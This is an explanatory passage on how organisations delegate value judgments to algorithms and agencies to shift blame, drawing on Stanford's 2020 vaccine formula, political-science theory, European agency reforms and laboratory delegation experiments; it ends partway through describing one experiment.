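# Delegating Value Judgments to AI to Avoid Blame

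## How shifting a decision can shift the blame

Organisations use algorithms and AI systems to make or guide many decisions about people, such as who gets a scarce vaccine first, who waits for trial in jail, or how many hours of home care a frail person receives. Each of these decisions involves a value judgment, a choice between aims or between people that facts alone cannot settle. Someone loses by the choice, and whoever made it can expect blame. Political scientists call it blame avoidance when people act to reduce the blame they will receive rather than to get the best result. One old way to avoid blame is to give the decision to a committee, an agency or a subordinate, and an algorithm can serve the same purpose.

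In this section, the principal is the person or body with the power to make a decision, and the delegate is whoever or whatever receives it from them. The delegate may be a formula of a few lines or a model trained on millions of records. Even a very simple formula can become the main subject of a dispute, as happened at a California hospital in December 2020.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses of the new Pfizer vaccine against Covid-19 and many more staff who wanted one. Its officials used a formula to rank employees. Only seven of about 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors still in training, who do much of the bedside work) made the list, while higher-ranking doctors with less exposure to patients did, according to the ProPublica reporting in Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*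 (2020). About 100 residents and fellows protested on 18 December, the day the hospital had planned a photo opportunity for the first injections.

MIT Technology Review then published the formula. *Incident 91* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from automated systems, describes three categories of points, based on the employee's age, the employee's job and guidelines from the California Department of Public Health, with a maximum score of 3.48. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that older staff and the very youngest earned points for age. Job points depended on the prevalence of Covid-19 and the "percent positive" in the employee's role and department, and on the role's share of all the tests the hospital had collected.

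Prevalence divides positive cases by all employees, while percent positivity divides them by only those who took a test. A study of staff tests from March to June 2020, posted by Stanford Health Care, found that 142 of 24,081 employees had tested positive, a prevalence of 0.59%, while percent positivity was 1.84%. Both figures depend on who gets tested. A role's share of all tests depends on that and on how many people hold the job, so it is a poor guide to each person's risk.

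The table shows how such a formula would score a 68-year-old radiologist who works from home and a 29-year-old resident who works in the emergency department every day. Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, described employees like these on Twitter at the time. The table uses Stanford's categories with fictional points.

| | Radiologist, 68 | Resident, 29 |
|---|---|---|
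| Age, at 0.01 a year | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Bonus for the oldest and youngest staff | 0.50 | 0 |
| Infection and testing figures for job and department | 0.40 | 0 |
| State guidelines | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.58 | 0.79 |

The zero in the resident's job row follows what the residents reported. They had no "location", such as a particular nursing unit, and so received no points for it, as Palo Alto Online (2020) learned from an email. Suppose somebody fills in the blank with 0.60, a fictional figure for the emergency department. The resident rises to 1.39 but is still behind. Putting her first requires a decision about age, such as dropping the age bonus, which lowers the radiologist to 1.08. Checking the data could reveal a mistake like the blank, but it couldn't show whether to drop the bonus, because that changes what the hospital is trying to do.

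The weights on age and exposure were therefore value judgments. Medical data can show how much more often the virus kills people of 68 than people of 29, and how often emergency doctors catch it, but not whether a hospital should first protect the staff most likely to die or the staff most likely to infect a patient, or whether ten months of intubating people earns a doctor a place near the front. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health policy researcher at Berkeley, looked at the formula for the San Francisco Chronicle. The resulting article, Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, reports that he thought the formula gave too much weight to the risk of falling ill and too little to the risk of infection.

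Neighbouring hospitals had faced the same choice. At UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco, a group of doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone who worked in Covid-19 units and emergency rooms, including janitors, into one priority group, partly because vaccinating them might also protect vulnerable people around them. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and residents. Kaiser Permanente never considered an algorithm; Stephen Parodi, who led its Covid-19 response, said the task "can't be delegated to anyone but our experts". Like Stanford's, these were value judgments, but people made them directly and treated them as value judgments.

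Stanford's leaders gave more than one explanation for the outcome. Tim Morrison, the director of the ambulatory care team, told the protesters, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, apologised by email for "several unintended missteps" in what he called a principled plan, and wrote that the low priority for residents "was not the intent at all", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020). In a statement carried by Palo Alto Online, Stanford also took "complete responsibility".

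In a letter of 17 December, the chief residents wrote that officials had admitted the error on Tuesday the 15th and had still not changed the list for Friday. If that is right, the outcome by Friday was no longer just a fault in a formula, because people knew about it and let it stand. Obermeyer told the Chronicle that "No one should hide behind 'an error in the algorithm'" when they had designed the algorithm themselves.

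The formula did a poor job of protecting the leadership from blame. One protester did shout "Algorithms suck!", but the crowd wanted an explanation from the leadership, and it got an apology, a new approach the same evening and more than 2,000 vaccinations by the end of the weekend. Nobody can tell from this one case whether people would have been angrier if a named committee had drawn up the same list. Nothing in it suggests that officials built the formula to avoid blame, and they may well have thought it the fairest method available, but they could still point to it when the list went wrong.

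### Why blame weighs more than credit

The standard account of why anyone would want something else to blame comes from the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses, real or potential, than to gains of the same size. Politicians therefore keep some issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, or pass the buck, even where a different course would make better policy. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) applied the same asymmetry to party messaging, arguing that attacks on opponents appeal to politicians because people pay more attention to negative information.

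Hospital managers do not stand for election, so the argument has to be extended somewhat to cover them. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) provide a basis for this. Summarizing the research, they report that officeholders also want to protect their reputation, institutional power and policy plans, and that blame can damage any of these.

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Presentational strategies concern what people say, such as excuses, spin and well-timed apologies. Policy strategies concern what people do, and include following a fixed protocol so that no single choice looks like their own. Agency strategies determine who formally decides, such as by giving a task to a contractor or a separate body. Unusually, an algorithm can serve all three strategies at once. A points formula, for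 example, is a fixed protocol, can be named as the formal decision-maker, and provides a ready-made excuse in "our algorithm didn't work".

Handing over the decision has a price, though, and the political scientist Morris Fiorina built his 1982 account of delegation around it. He asked why legislators so often pass a broad statute and leave an agency to write the painful rules, when they could write the rules themselves and let courts enforce them. His answer was that delegation shifts responsibility. When the agency's rules hurt someone, part of the anger goes to the agency. When the rules help someone, part of the gratitude goes there too. Delegation appeals to the legislator when the blame it removes is worth more than the credit it costs. (Leaving the statute vague is part of the method, and people who write down goals for AI systems face a similar temptation.)

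A small piece of arithmetic makes the trade-off easier to handle. It is an illustration, simpler than Fiorina's own model. Let p be the chance that the decision turns out badly, B the blame if it does, and C the credit if it goes well. Delegating shifts a share s of the blame and loses a share c of the credit. The delegate may also choose differently from how the principal would have chosen, at a loss of L. A principal who keeps the decision can expect (1 − p)·C − p·B. One who delegates can expect (1 − c)·(1 − p)·C − (1 − s)·p·B − L. Subtract the first from the second, and delegation pays when

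s·p·B > c·(1 − p)·C + L.

With p = 0.3, B = 100, C = 30, c = 0.2 and L = 5, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.7 × 30 + 5 = 9.2. If delegating shifts 40% of the blame, the left-hand side is 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12, and the principal does better to delegate. If it shifts only 20%, the left-hand side is 6, and the principal does better to keep the decision. The two sides are equal when delegating shifts a little under 31% of the blame.

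This result depends mostly on Weaver's asymmetry between blame and credit. If the two are equal, at 30 each, the left-hand side cannot exceed 9, so delegation is not worthwhile even if all the blame moves to the delegate. At s = 0.2, delegation becomes worthwhile once the chance of a bad outcome exceeds about 42%, which is one reason to expect principals to delegate the decisions they least expect to go well.

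There is some evidence that blame moves more easily than credit (s is larger than c). Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance, as reported in The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*. This finding doesn't show whether the public also shifts blame to the managers.

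A principal who writes a formula and delegates to it can in principle bring L close to zero, because the formula does what it was written to do. An agency, by contrast, has managers with views of their own and may do things the legislature dislikes. In the example, L = 0 cuts the right-hand side to 4.2, so even a 20% shift of blame is enough. A self-written formula therefore appeals to someone who wants to keep control and avoid the blame. In practice, people who write a formula do not always foresee its results. If Sehgal's account is true, Stanford's officials got a list they had not wanted, so L was unexpectedly large.

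### Agency laundering and the responsibility gap

The arithmetic counts blame as a loss to the principal, but it doesn't cover whether the principal deserves it. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham take up that question in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They start from the idea that being morally responsible for something means owing other people an explanation of it. On their account, agency laundering hides the source of a decision by mixing the principal's part in it with the workings of a committee, a procedure or a machine, much as money laundering hides the source of illicit cash by mixing it with legitimate income.

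In their main example, which involves no computer, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but does not want to face the colleagues who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish the subject. When the colleagues complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

From this case Rubel and colleagues draw five conditions. Someone launders their agency when:

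1. they are morally responsible for some area of decisions;
2. they see to it that some process, person or body plays a causal part in what happens there;
3. they credit that process, openly or by implication, with qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. by doing so they obscure how far they themselves caused the result;
5. as a consequence they fail to give a proper account of events for which they are responsible.

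All five conditions have to hold, so blaming the computer afterwards is not enough. The principal must have given the process its role and vouched for it. The subject may have deserved to be abolished, but the chair was wrong to make it impossible for her colleagues to ask for her reasons, since as far as they could see she had none beyond having set up a committee.

The fifth condition keeps honest delegation from counting as laundering. In a second version of the story, the chair knows just as well how the vote will go, but sets up the committee because she believes departments should govern themselves. Her colleagues are owed an explanation of why she formed the committee, and in this version they can get one. The two chairs do the same thing with the same result and differ only in their reasons, so laundering is hard to detect from outside. This reliance on reasons also fits a little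 awkwardly with another of the paper's cases. When reporters found that Facebook's automated advertising system offered anti-Semitic audience categories, the company explained that algorithms had generated them from what users typed into their profiles. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering even if Facebook was only negligent. So a deployer, an organisation that puts an algorithm to use, can launder its agency without having set out to escape blame.

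Houston's school district failed to give a proper account of why teachers lost their jobs. It rated teachers with a proprietary statistical measure based on their pupils' test results, and in the first three years it pushed out 20% to 25% of those rated ineffective. The district defended the measure as a reliable gauge of pupils' progress. But progress has many causes besides the teacher, so the reason given to those who lost their jobs was probably not true of them. Teachers also could not get a wrong score corrected. The district said a re-analysis would be costly and might change every other teacher's score.

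Rubel and colleagues contrast this with a Wisconsin criminal case, in which a judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a commercial risk score that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge also gave his own reasons, based on Loomis's conduct and record, and the state's supreme court ruled that such a score always needs support from independent factors. Rubel and colleagues see no laundering in this case, but they would if the judge had merely written that he agreed with the score. They concede that a judge might make up reasons afterwards to fit the score. This seems a real weakness, because a principal could then pass their test by writing plausible reasons that played no part in the decision.

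Stanford comes close to meeting the conditions for laundering. The hospital was responsible for the list, gave the formula a central part, and presented the plan as principled. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) accuses its administrators of trying to hide behind the complexity of the system, which, if true, would meet the fourth condition. The hospital's apology and statement of responsibility are evidence against laundering. But an account, in the philosophers' sense, would have to explain why the formula gave age the weight it did, and the hospital declined to discuss the formula with the Chronicle.

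People often confuse laundering with what the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004 called the responsibility gap. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, such as a toy that adapts to a new home and injures a child there. He argued that nobody has enough control to be responsible for the injury, because nobody set the rules the toy acted on or could have predicted them. In laundering, by contrast, someone is to blame, but the process makes it hard to see who.

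Rubel and colleagues leave open whether true gaps exist, but they point out how useful the idea is to a launderer. The toy's maker chose to sell it, and perhaps to sell it without testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the maker then pleads that machine learning is opaque and that no one could have known, the plea draws attention away from those choices.

The Stanford case left no room for a gap in responsibility, because the formula did not learn. Karen Hao, one of the two reporters who broke the story, described the formula to Marketplace as rules "codified into numbers". Anyone with the staff list could have run it and found seven residents near the top. The word "algorithm" can still suggest machine learning, and the AI Incident Database files the case under that heading, although its own description calls the formula rules-based.

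### Other reasons to delegate

Principals have many legitimate reasons to use an algorithm. It may cost less than a panel of experts, especially when thousands of cases come in every week. It treats like cases alike, whenever they come in. It may be less biased than the people it replaces, though that depends on what went into it. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, a study of how people judge human and algorithmic vaccine allocation, notes that people find it harder to rank everyone when an allocation has to consider more facts about each person.

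Credible impartiality is the reason hardest to tell apart from blame avoidance, because a principal with either motive may buy the same software. Friends, department heads and donors will lobby a hospital committee that ranks its own colleagues, and even an honest ranking will look like favouritism to those at the bottom. A formula fixed in advance lets the committee refuse all the lobbying, and it also spares the committee some of the blame for favouritism it did not show.

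The inequality shows why delegation alone proves little about whether a principal wanted to avoid blame. Suppose the algorithm also saves the principal 10 in staff time. That exceeds the 9.2 on the right-hand side, so the principal will delegate even if no blame shifts. Suppose instead that it saves 5 and shifts 20% of the blame, worth 6. The principal will then delegate only because of the two benefits combined. Only the second principal delegated partly to escape blame, but both could truthfully say that they did it to save money.

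So three questions need separate answers: whether delegating reduces blame (the effect), whether principals think it does (the expectation), and whether they delegate for that reason (the motive). In the inequality, the effect is the true value of s, and the expectation is the principal's estimate of s. The motive depends on whether the principal would have decided differently if that estimate had been zero.

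An experiment can measure the effect directly. Researchers show people the same bad outcome, randomly tell some that an official chose it and others that the official relied on an algorithm, and compare how much blame each group assigns. Outside the laboratory, the nearest substitute is a comparison of blame before and after a reorganisation, such as Norway's hospital reform. Shifting blame may not help leaders, and may even hurt them. In survey experiments on political crises, Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, found that executives who accepted blame kept more public support than those who deflected it, because respondents thought better of their leadership. The study tested what leaders say after something has gone wrong, so it is more relevant to Morrison's words to the protesters than to the choice to use a formula.

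Researchers have to measure principals' expectations before the outcome is known, either by asking them how much blame they foresee or by paying them for accurate predictions. These expectations can be wrong. A manager who expects delegating to remove 40% of the blame will delegate even if it turns out to remove none, and a study of only the public's reactions would not explain why.

Motive is the hardest to establish. Asking managers helps only a little, because those who delegate to avoid blame have reason to cite efficiency instead. Better evidence comes from situations in which exposure to blame changes while cost and accuracy stay the same. If principals rely on the algorithm more when their decisions become public, savings cannot explain the increase. Documents from the time of the choice can also help, such as any Stanford records from before December 2020 of why officials preferred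 a points formula to a committee like UCSF's. Morrison's remark to the protesters came after the list had failed, so it is evidence only of how he defended the list.

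## Norway's hospital reform and other moves to separate agencies

Governments delegated difficult decisions to separate agencies long before they could delegate them to algorithms, so agencies offer a longer record of how delegation affects blame. Scholars of public administration call it agencification when a government moves public tasks from its ministries to agencies with their own managers. Dan, in *The Effects of Agency Reform in Europe*, defines such an agency by its structural separation from the ministry and its more businesslike way of working. The Dutch land registry, vehicle authority and central bank are all bodies of this kind. Van Thiel, Soetekouw and colleagues, in *ZBO-evaluaties*, put the Dutch total at more than 700 organisations, with over 100,000 staff and spending of more than 80 billion euros.

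The official case for agencies is mostly that managers who know the work and are free to run it will do it more cheaply, try new methods and pay more attention to the people they serve. Distance from politics is also supposed to help a body that supervises banks or approves pesticides treat everyone alike, whatever the minister prefers.

The evidence for these benefits is thin. Dan collected 72 European studies of agencies and found that only five contained evidence on outcomes for the public, such as better health or more satisfied users. Many of the others reported better management and more attention to results. But of the 28 studies he examined closely, 13 described problems with coordination, fragmentation or organisational stability. In one statistical summary in the review, efficiency most often stayed the same, but it rose more often than it fell.

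If agencies do not clearly save money, ministers may like them as a way to avoid blame. An angry public can blame the agency's head instead of the minister, and Dutch ministers answer to parliament only in part for what their autonomous bodies do. Hood and Fiorina both expected delegation to attract politicians for this reason.

Weak evidence of savings does little to show that ministers had that motive, though, because they may simply have followed a fashion. Van Thiel (2004), in *Trends in the Public Sector*, analysed 124 decisions that created 392 Dutch bodies between 1950 and 1993, and concluded that their spread was "more a trend than a well-informed choice". Dan's review gives a similar account of Norway, where reformers who set up single-purpose agencies cared less about economics than reformers elsewhere did, and more about joining an international movement.

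### Blame before and after the Norwegian reform

In 2002 the Norwegian state took over the public hospitals from the counties and organised them as "health enterprises" with partly independent managers. The reformers expected more efficiency, clearer accountability and less bureaucracy. An early study in Dan's review found that the hospitals gained managerial and financial autonomy, but that political control over them also increased.

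The Danish political scientist Peter Mortensen used the reform to test whether reorganising a service changes who gets the blame for it. In *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects* (2013), he analysed more than 1,200 newspaper articles about health care in Norway from before and after 2002, recording whom the newspapers blamed for problems and whom they credited for successes. After the reform, the newspapers blamed central state authorities less for problems in health care. The shift was delayed, but Mortensen describes it as substantial, and it remained when he varied the statistical model.

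This result is surprising because the state had just become the owner of the hospitals. One possible explanation is that the county politicians who ran the hospitals before the reform were more willing to blame the state than the managers who replaced them. In *It's the Central Government's Fault*, Mortensen (2012) coded nearly 500 public statements by elected regional officials defending unpopular health care cuts, and found that they most often blamed the central government. Norwegian county politicians had the same reason to do so, while a manager employed by a state-owned enterprise has more to lose by it. If this is what happened, the reform protected the government largely by taking the hospitals away from its elected critics, without having to persuade anyone that the state was less responsible. This mechanism is a guess, and counting who got blamed cannot confirm it.

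The delay makes the result harder to interpret. It may have occurred because journalists and patients needed time to learn who now decides what. But a longer gap between a reform and its supposed effect also leaves more time for something else, such as a new budget or a new government, to have caused the change. Comparing one country with its own past cannot fully rule this out, and newspaper coverage is only a rough guide to what voters think.

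The Norwegian case is still fairly good evidence about the effect of delegation, since it deals with real problems over a long period, but it is weak evidence about ministers' motives. A minister who wanted only to avoid blame for hospitals would be unlikely to start by taking ownership of them, and one who hoped for quick relief would have been disappointed. When the shift in blame is delayed, much of the benefit may go to whoever holds the office next.

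### A railway that answered back

Denmark did something similar with its national railway, DSB. In 1999 it made DSB an independent public company with its own board, and the transport ministry paid the company under a contract to run a set amount of traffic at a set quality. The official reason was that the railway had to be free of day-to-day politics to compete in a market.

Mortensen (2016), in *Agencification and Blame Shifting*, studied the transformation of the railway DSB between 1995 and 2007. Earlier evaluations of agencies had looked almost entirely at performance. Mortensen instead examined how readily the agency's managers blamed their political principals when the public criticised the railway, and how the reform affected the way ministers and members of parliament assigned blame. Fiorina's bargain depends on this behaviour, because a minister gains little by creating an agency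 if its director publicly blames the minister's budget cuts.

Something close to that happened in 2002, when the private operator Arriva won a tender for trains in central Jutland that DSB had run until then. DSB and the minister traded accusations of cheating and unequal treatment in the press. The 1999 reform had let the minister choose between operators, but it had also given DSB its own interests and the freedom to defend them.

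The reform also did not visibly protect the minister in the newspapers. In three national papers, 5.5% of the DSB articles that held somebody responsible put the main responsibility on the transport minister before the reform, and 6.6% did after it, a difference small enough to be chance. Most articles had always held the railway itself responsible, so the reform could shift little blame away from the minister. After 1999, the minister's share of the blame also tended to rise when coverage was most critical, which is when protection would have mattered most.

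The coverage also casts doubt on whether blame is easier to shift than credit, as Moynihan and Nielsen's study of elected officials had suggested. The minister got the main responsibility in 7.1% of the critical articles and only 2.5% of the favourable ones. If that is typical, delegation benefits ministers less than it appears to, because they keep a larger share of the blame than of the credit.

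### An experiment with damaged streets

Newspaper studies compare different periods, between which much else may have changed. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, avoided that problem with an experiment. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in Normaltown, where elected politicians used taxes to maintain the streets, and showed them three photographs of badly damaged roads. They rated the quality of the streets at 8.6 out of 100 on average, so the participants clearly saw a failure.

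Each participant then read one of four randomly assigned versions of a text from the local government's website. One version didn't say who managed the repairs. The others named the politicians, managers in a unit inside the local government, or managers at a private firm under contract. James and colleagues then asked how much the politicians were to blame for several aspects of the service, including its budget, its standards and the state of the roads in the photographs, and averaged the answers.

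| Who managed the repairs, according to the text | Average blame of politicians, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private firm under contract | 77.9 |
| The politicians themselves | 80.6 |

People who read that the in-house unit managed the work blamed the politicians 4.2 points less than people who read that the politicians managed it (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8), but no less than people who read nothing about who managed it. So delegation removed only the extra blame that politicians attract when citizens see them running a failing service.

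A fall from 80.6 to 76.4 removes about 5% of the blame. If s in the inequality for delegation were 0.05, it would seldom be enough by itself to make delegation worthwhile. With the earlier illustrative values, the principal benefits only when s is above 0.14, even if the delegate does exactly what the principal wants. However, a survey scale does not measure votes. James and colleagues point out that people usually have to be very dissatisfied before they complain or vote against those in office, so a small reduction from a very high level might still stop some of them from doing either.

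The result for the private firm is the most disputed part of the study. Hood had suggested contracting out as a way to avoid blame, but it did not clearly help the politicians of Normaltown. James and colleagues suggest that people held the choice of a private firm against the politicians, and cite a poll in which 40% of citizens were concerned about private companies in public services, compared with 27% for charities and voluntary organisations. This explanation is plausible, but the data do not show that an in-house unit protects politicians better than a firm, because the two reductions in blame, 4.2 and 2.7 points, were not statistically different.

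*A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (2025), a larger study with 3,600 participants, covered the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out reduced blame. The effects were typically weaker in the two East Asian settings. It seems safest to conclude that delegation can reduce blame for politicians, usually by a modest amount that depends on what people think of the delegate.

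The Normaltown participants learned who managed the repairs from a neutral text, not from a politician's excuse, and this may be why the information did the politicians no great harm. Miller and Reeves found that leaders do better to accept blame than to deflect it, so a politician may gain more if citizens already know about the arrangement than if the politician brings it up after a failure. English councils seem well placed for this. James and colleagues checked the websites of 20 councils and found that 16 described street maintenance as the work of managers inside the local government, while only one gave politicians an active part in running it.

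### Why so few Dutch agencies are evaluated

Ministers who create agencies to get better results should want to know whether they are getting them. A 2007 Dutch law also requires the responsible minister to evaluate each autonomous body (ZBO) every five years and send the report to parliament. Van Thiel (2022), in *Blame avoidance, scapegoats and spin*, found that only 14.4% of these bodies were evaluated as often as required.

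An earlier inventory described by van Thiel and colleagues had put the figure at 30%. Of the 118 bodies or groups of bodies it listed, 23 had never been evaluated. Timing may explain part of the shortfall, because at the end of 2016 the law had applied to many of the bodies for less than five years. But the government showed little urgency. When a parliamentary inquiry recommended more frequent and more systematic evaluations, the cabinet replied that the law already provided for one every five years, and did not address its own ministers' failure to comply.

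Van Thiel tried to use Hood's theory of blame avoidance to explain the gap. A minister who never orders an evaluation doesn't have to defend a bad one, and if something goes wrong, can truthfully say that nobody had reported a problem. The main rival explanation is that politicians have little time and better uses for it. The American political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators would rather wait for a "fire alarm", such as a complaint from the public, than check regularly for problems.

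The Dutch parliament's handling of the reports it received fits the fire alarm model better. Van Thiel and colleagues followed 18 reports on ten bodies and found that the lower house never discussed ten of the reports. The other eight concerned only four bodies, most of which were already the subject of a long dispute, for instance about their legal status or finances. Three parliamentary clerks confirmed that members take little interest in these bodies unless there is a problem.

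Blame avoidance might explain why a minister would rather not order a report, but it does not easily explain why the opposition, which would benefit from a damaging report, did not insist on one, or why members ignored reports already on their agenda. The reports were not very dangerous to ministers in any case. Few of those that van Thiel and colleagues assessed contained a verdict on whether the separation from the ministry had succeeded, and most were based on interviews with the people involved.

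The missing evaluations do not support the theory either. If ministers were avoiding bad news, the gaps should be concentrated among the bodies most likely to produce it, but van Thiel found no clear pattern in which bodies were evaluated more or less often. An earlier conference version of the study (van Thiel 2016) did report several cases of gaming, staging and other ways of avoiding blame, so the motive was probably present in some instances. Lack of interest still better explains the general neglect.

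Why a government neglects an agency makes little difference to the people who depend on it. Nobody checks whether the agency works, and the minister has an excuse, even if nobody planned it. Organisations can neglect an algorithm in the same way, perhaps more easily, since there are no meetings or annual reports to draw attention to it.

### An agency and an algorithm as delegates

Deployers also give many of the same official reasons for using an algorithm as governments give for creating an agency. The Normaltown results suggest that public attitudes to the delegate will matter, so an algorithm that people distrust might protect its deployer from blame no better than an unpopular contractor would.

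The main difference between an agency and an algorithm is that an agency has a head, whom parliament can question and a minister can dismiss, so the public has someone to blame. Bertelli and Van Ryzin, in *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance*, tested this with 1,105 American adults, using failures in government loans to small businesses and in agricultural inspections. Evidence of failure made people less willing to vote for the incumbent, but less so when they could identify an administrator responsible for the work. An algorithm cannot resign or be dismissed, so on this evidence it should divert less blame from politicians than an agency does.

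However, the head of an agency can also blame the minister publicly, for example by telling a parliamentary committee that the minister set two incompatible targets or refused the money to meet them. DSB fought its minister in the newspapers, and elected regional officials routinely blamed the government above them. An algorithm built on incompatible targets still produces results and can't object. Whatever blame it does draw away from the principal is therefore less likely to come back, at least until an outsider obtains the formula and works out what it was designed to do.

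That is easier than with an agency in one respect, because anyone with the data can rerun a points formula like Stanford's and try other weights. The meeting at which a hospital board decided to close a ward can't be rerun, and those who attended may remember it differently. But the deployer has to release the formula first, and even full access to a large trained model may not reveal why it ranked one person above another.

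The claim that an algorithm decided is also less accurate than the claim that an agency did. An agency absorbs blame partly because it deserves some of it. Its managers have real discretion and can use it badly, so a minister who says "the agency chose this" may be right. A fixed formula has no discretion, so a deployer who says "the algorithm chose this" leaves out the person who set the weights. When a model learns its weights from past records, no one sets them directly, but people still choose the records and the target.

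In practice, a company or agency is usually responsible for the algorithm too. The public can blame a company that sold the software much as it might blame a street contractor. A government can also have an agency design and run the algorithm, as England did with its exam regulator in 2020. The government can then hold an official responsible for the formula, but unlike the formula, that official can tell parliament what the government asked for.

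## Laboratory games: punishing people who delegate to a machine

In a laboratory, economists can change who or what a decision is delegated to and keep everything else the same, which no government reform does. Participants in their games divide real money, and some can delegate the decision. Those who lose out can then take money from whomever they hold responsible, and economists use the amount taken as a measure of blame. The early games used people as delegates, and later ones used algorithms and language models.

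### Letting someone else choose

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in groups of four with 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. One student, the principal, could give everybody 5 points, or could keep 9, give 9 to a second student, the delegate, and leave 1 for each of the other two, the receivers. The principal could also let the delegate choose between the same two divisions. Afterwards one receiver could give up a point to take away up to seven from the other players. Receivers stated what they would take away in each possible case before learning what had happened.

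When the principal chose the unfair division, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from the principal. When the delegate chose it, they took 3.96 from the delegate and only 1.31 from the principal, who had gained just as much. The principal therefore avoided about 69% of the punishment, far more than the roughly 5% in the Normaltown experiment. One likely reason is that the delegate in the game was free to choose fairly and made money by choosing unfairly.

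When principals delegated, 60% of the delegates picked the fair division, which gave the principal 4 points fewer than the unfair one. A principal who delegated could still expect 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly.

Bartling and Fischbacher also ran the game without the punishment stage. In that version 17% of principals delegated, compared with 56% when they could be punished. Since the two versions were otherwise the same, the difference is hard to explain except by a wish to avoid punishment. This is much better evidence of motive than anything in the Norwegian or Danish records, where other things changed along with exposure to blame.

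In another version, the principal could delegate only to a computerised die, which picked the unfair division with a known probability of 40%. The die, an early and very crude machine delegate, also reduced the principal's punishment, though by less than a person did. Receivers took 4.64 points from principals who chose the unfair division themselves and 2.98 from those whose die picked it, a reduction of about 36%.

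The human delegate and the die protected the principal in different ways. With a human delegate, receivers shifted punishment from the principal to the delegate, and the total they took from the two hardly changed (5.02 points when the principal chose, 5.27 when the delegate did). With the die, the total for the same two players fell from 4.99 to 3.66 points, presumably because receivers saw nobody else who deserved the punishment.

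### Delegates with no fair option

Perhaps these principals deserved some leniency, because delegating to a person or a die left the receivers a chance of getting 5 points, while choosing the unfair division left them none. Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman therefore designed a game in which delegating removed that chance. In the game, described in *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups* (Oexl, 2012), principals at a Californian university could split $20 equally among four people, but their delegates could choose only between two unfair splits. Both splits gave the principal and the delegate $9 each, and differed only in which receiver got the remaining $2.

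Delegating still reduced the punishment principals received. Receivers deducted $2.58 on average from principals who chose an unfair split themselves and $1.92 from those who had a delegate do it. Their deductions from the delegate rose from $0.95 to $1.72, although the delegate could not have produced a fair result.

Oexl and Grossman also tried a version in which the delegate could only press a button that started a random draw between the two unfair splits. Deductions from this delegate barely rose, from $1.06 to $1.20. Deductions from the principal fell from $2.17 to $1.64, but only 32 receivers took part, and whether the drop is statistically significant depends on the test. People seem to blame a delegate only for making a choice, even a pointless one. A fixed formula doesn't choose either, so it might reduce blame on the principal without being blamed much itself.

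These results do not fit Bartling and Fischbacher's explanation of their own findings. They measured a player's responsibility as that player's share in raising the probability of the unfair result, and this measure predicted punishments better than the inequality of the outcome or the unkindness of the player's intentions did. By that measure, the powerless delegate bears no responsibility and the principal bears all of it.

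Ignorance cannot explain the results either, since the receivers knew which options everyone had. Agency laundering requires principals to obscure their part in the result, but these principals obscured nothing and were still punished less. This suggests that publishing an algorithm's weights would not by itself stop a deployer from escaping some blame.

Oexl and Grossman also paid some principals for accurate predictions of the deductions. The 12 they asked in the main version expected to lose $3.04 for choosing unfairly and $1.42 for delegating, so they expected delegating to protect them more than it did. Even so, 13 of the 40 principals in that version chose an unfair split themselves, nearly as many as the 15 who delegated. Principals who expected delegating to save them more were no more likely to delegate, though the sample is far too small to settle the matter. Oexl suggests that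 handing harmful work to someone else may feel wrong in itself.

Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected to the whole method because the deductions may not measure blame at all. Players who take money from someone with a large share may not think that person did anything blameworthy. Hill gave people stories about legislators who delegate policy to an agency, and asked them directly how much blame each side deserved. Participants blamed the legislators significantly less when an agency had acted for them, even when the agency had no real power over the outcome. This agrees with the results of the games, which is reassuring because Hill measured blame directly, though without the real money used in the games.

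### An algorithm no better than a person

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, put an algorithm in the delegate's place. They recruited 149 people, with an average age of 23, at a German university in 2019. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants had five minutes for ten visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed three patterns, and participants picked the missing fourth from four options. On average they got 4.2 of the ten wrong.
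2. They learned who their delegate could be: for 76 of them another participant, for the other 73 an algorithm. A chart showed how many errors such a delegate made. Feier and colleagues had programmed the algorithm to do exactly as well as the people in the same session, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one to the other.
3. Each participant decided whether their own answers or the delegate's would count. The computer then drew one of the ten puzzles, and if the answer was right, a third person received extra money. The delegator's own pay did not depend on the answer.
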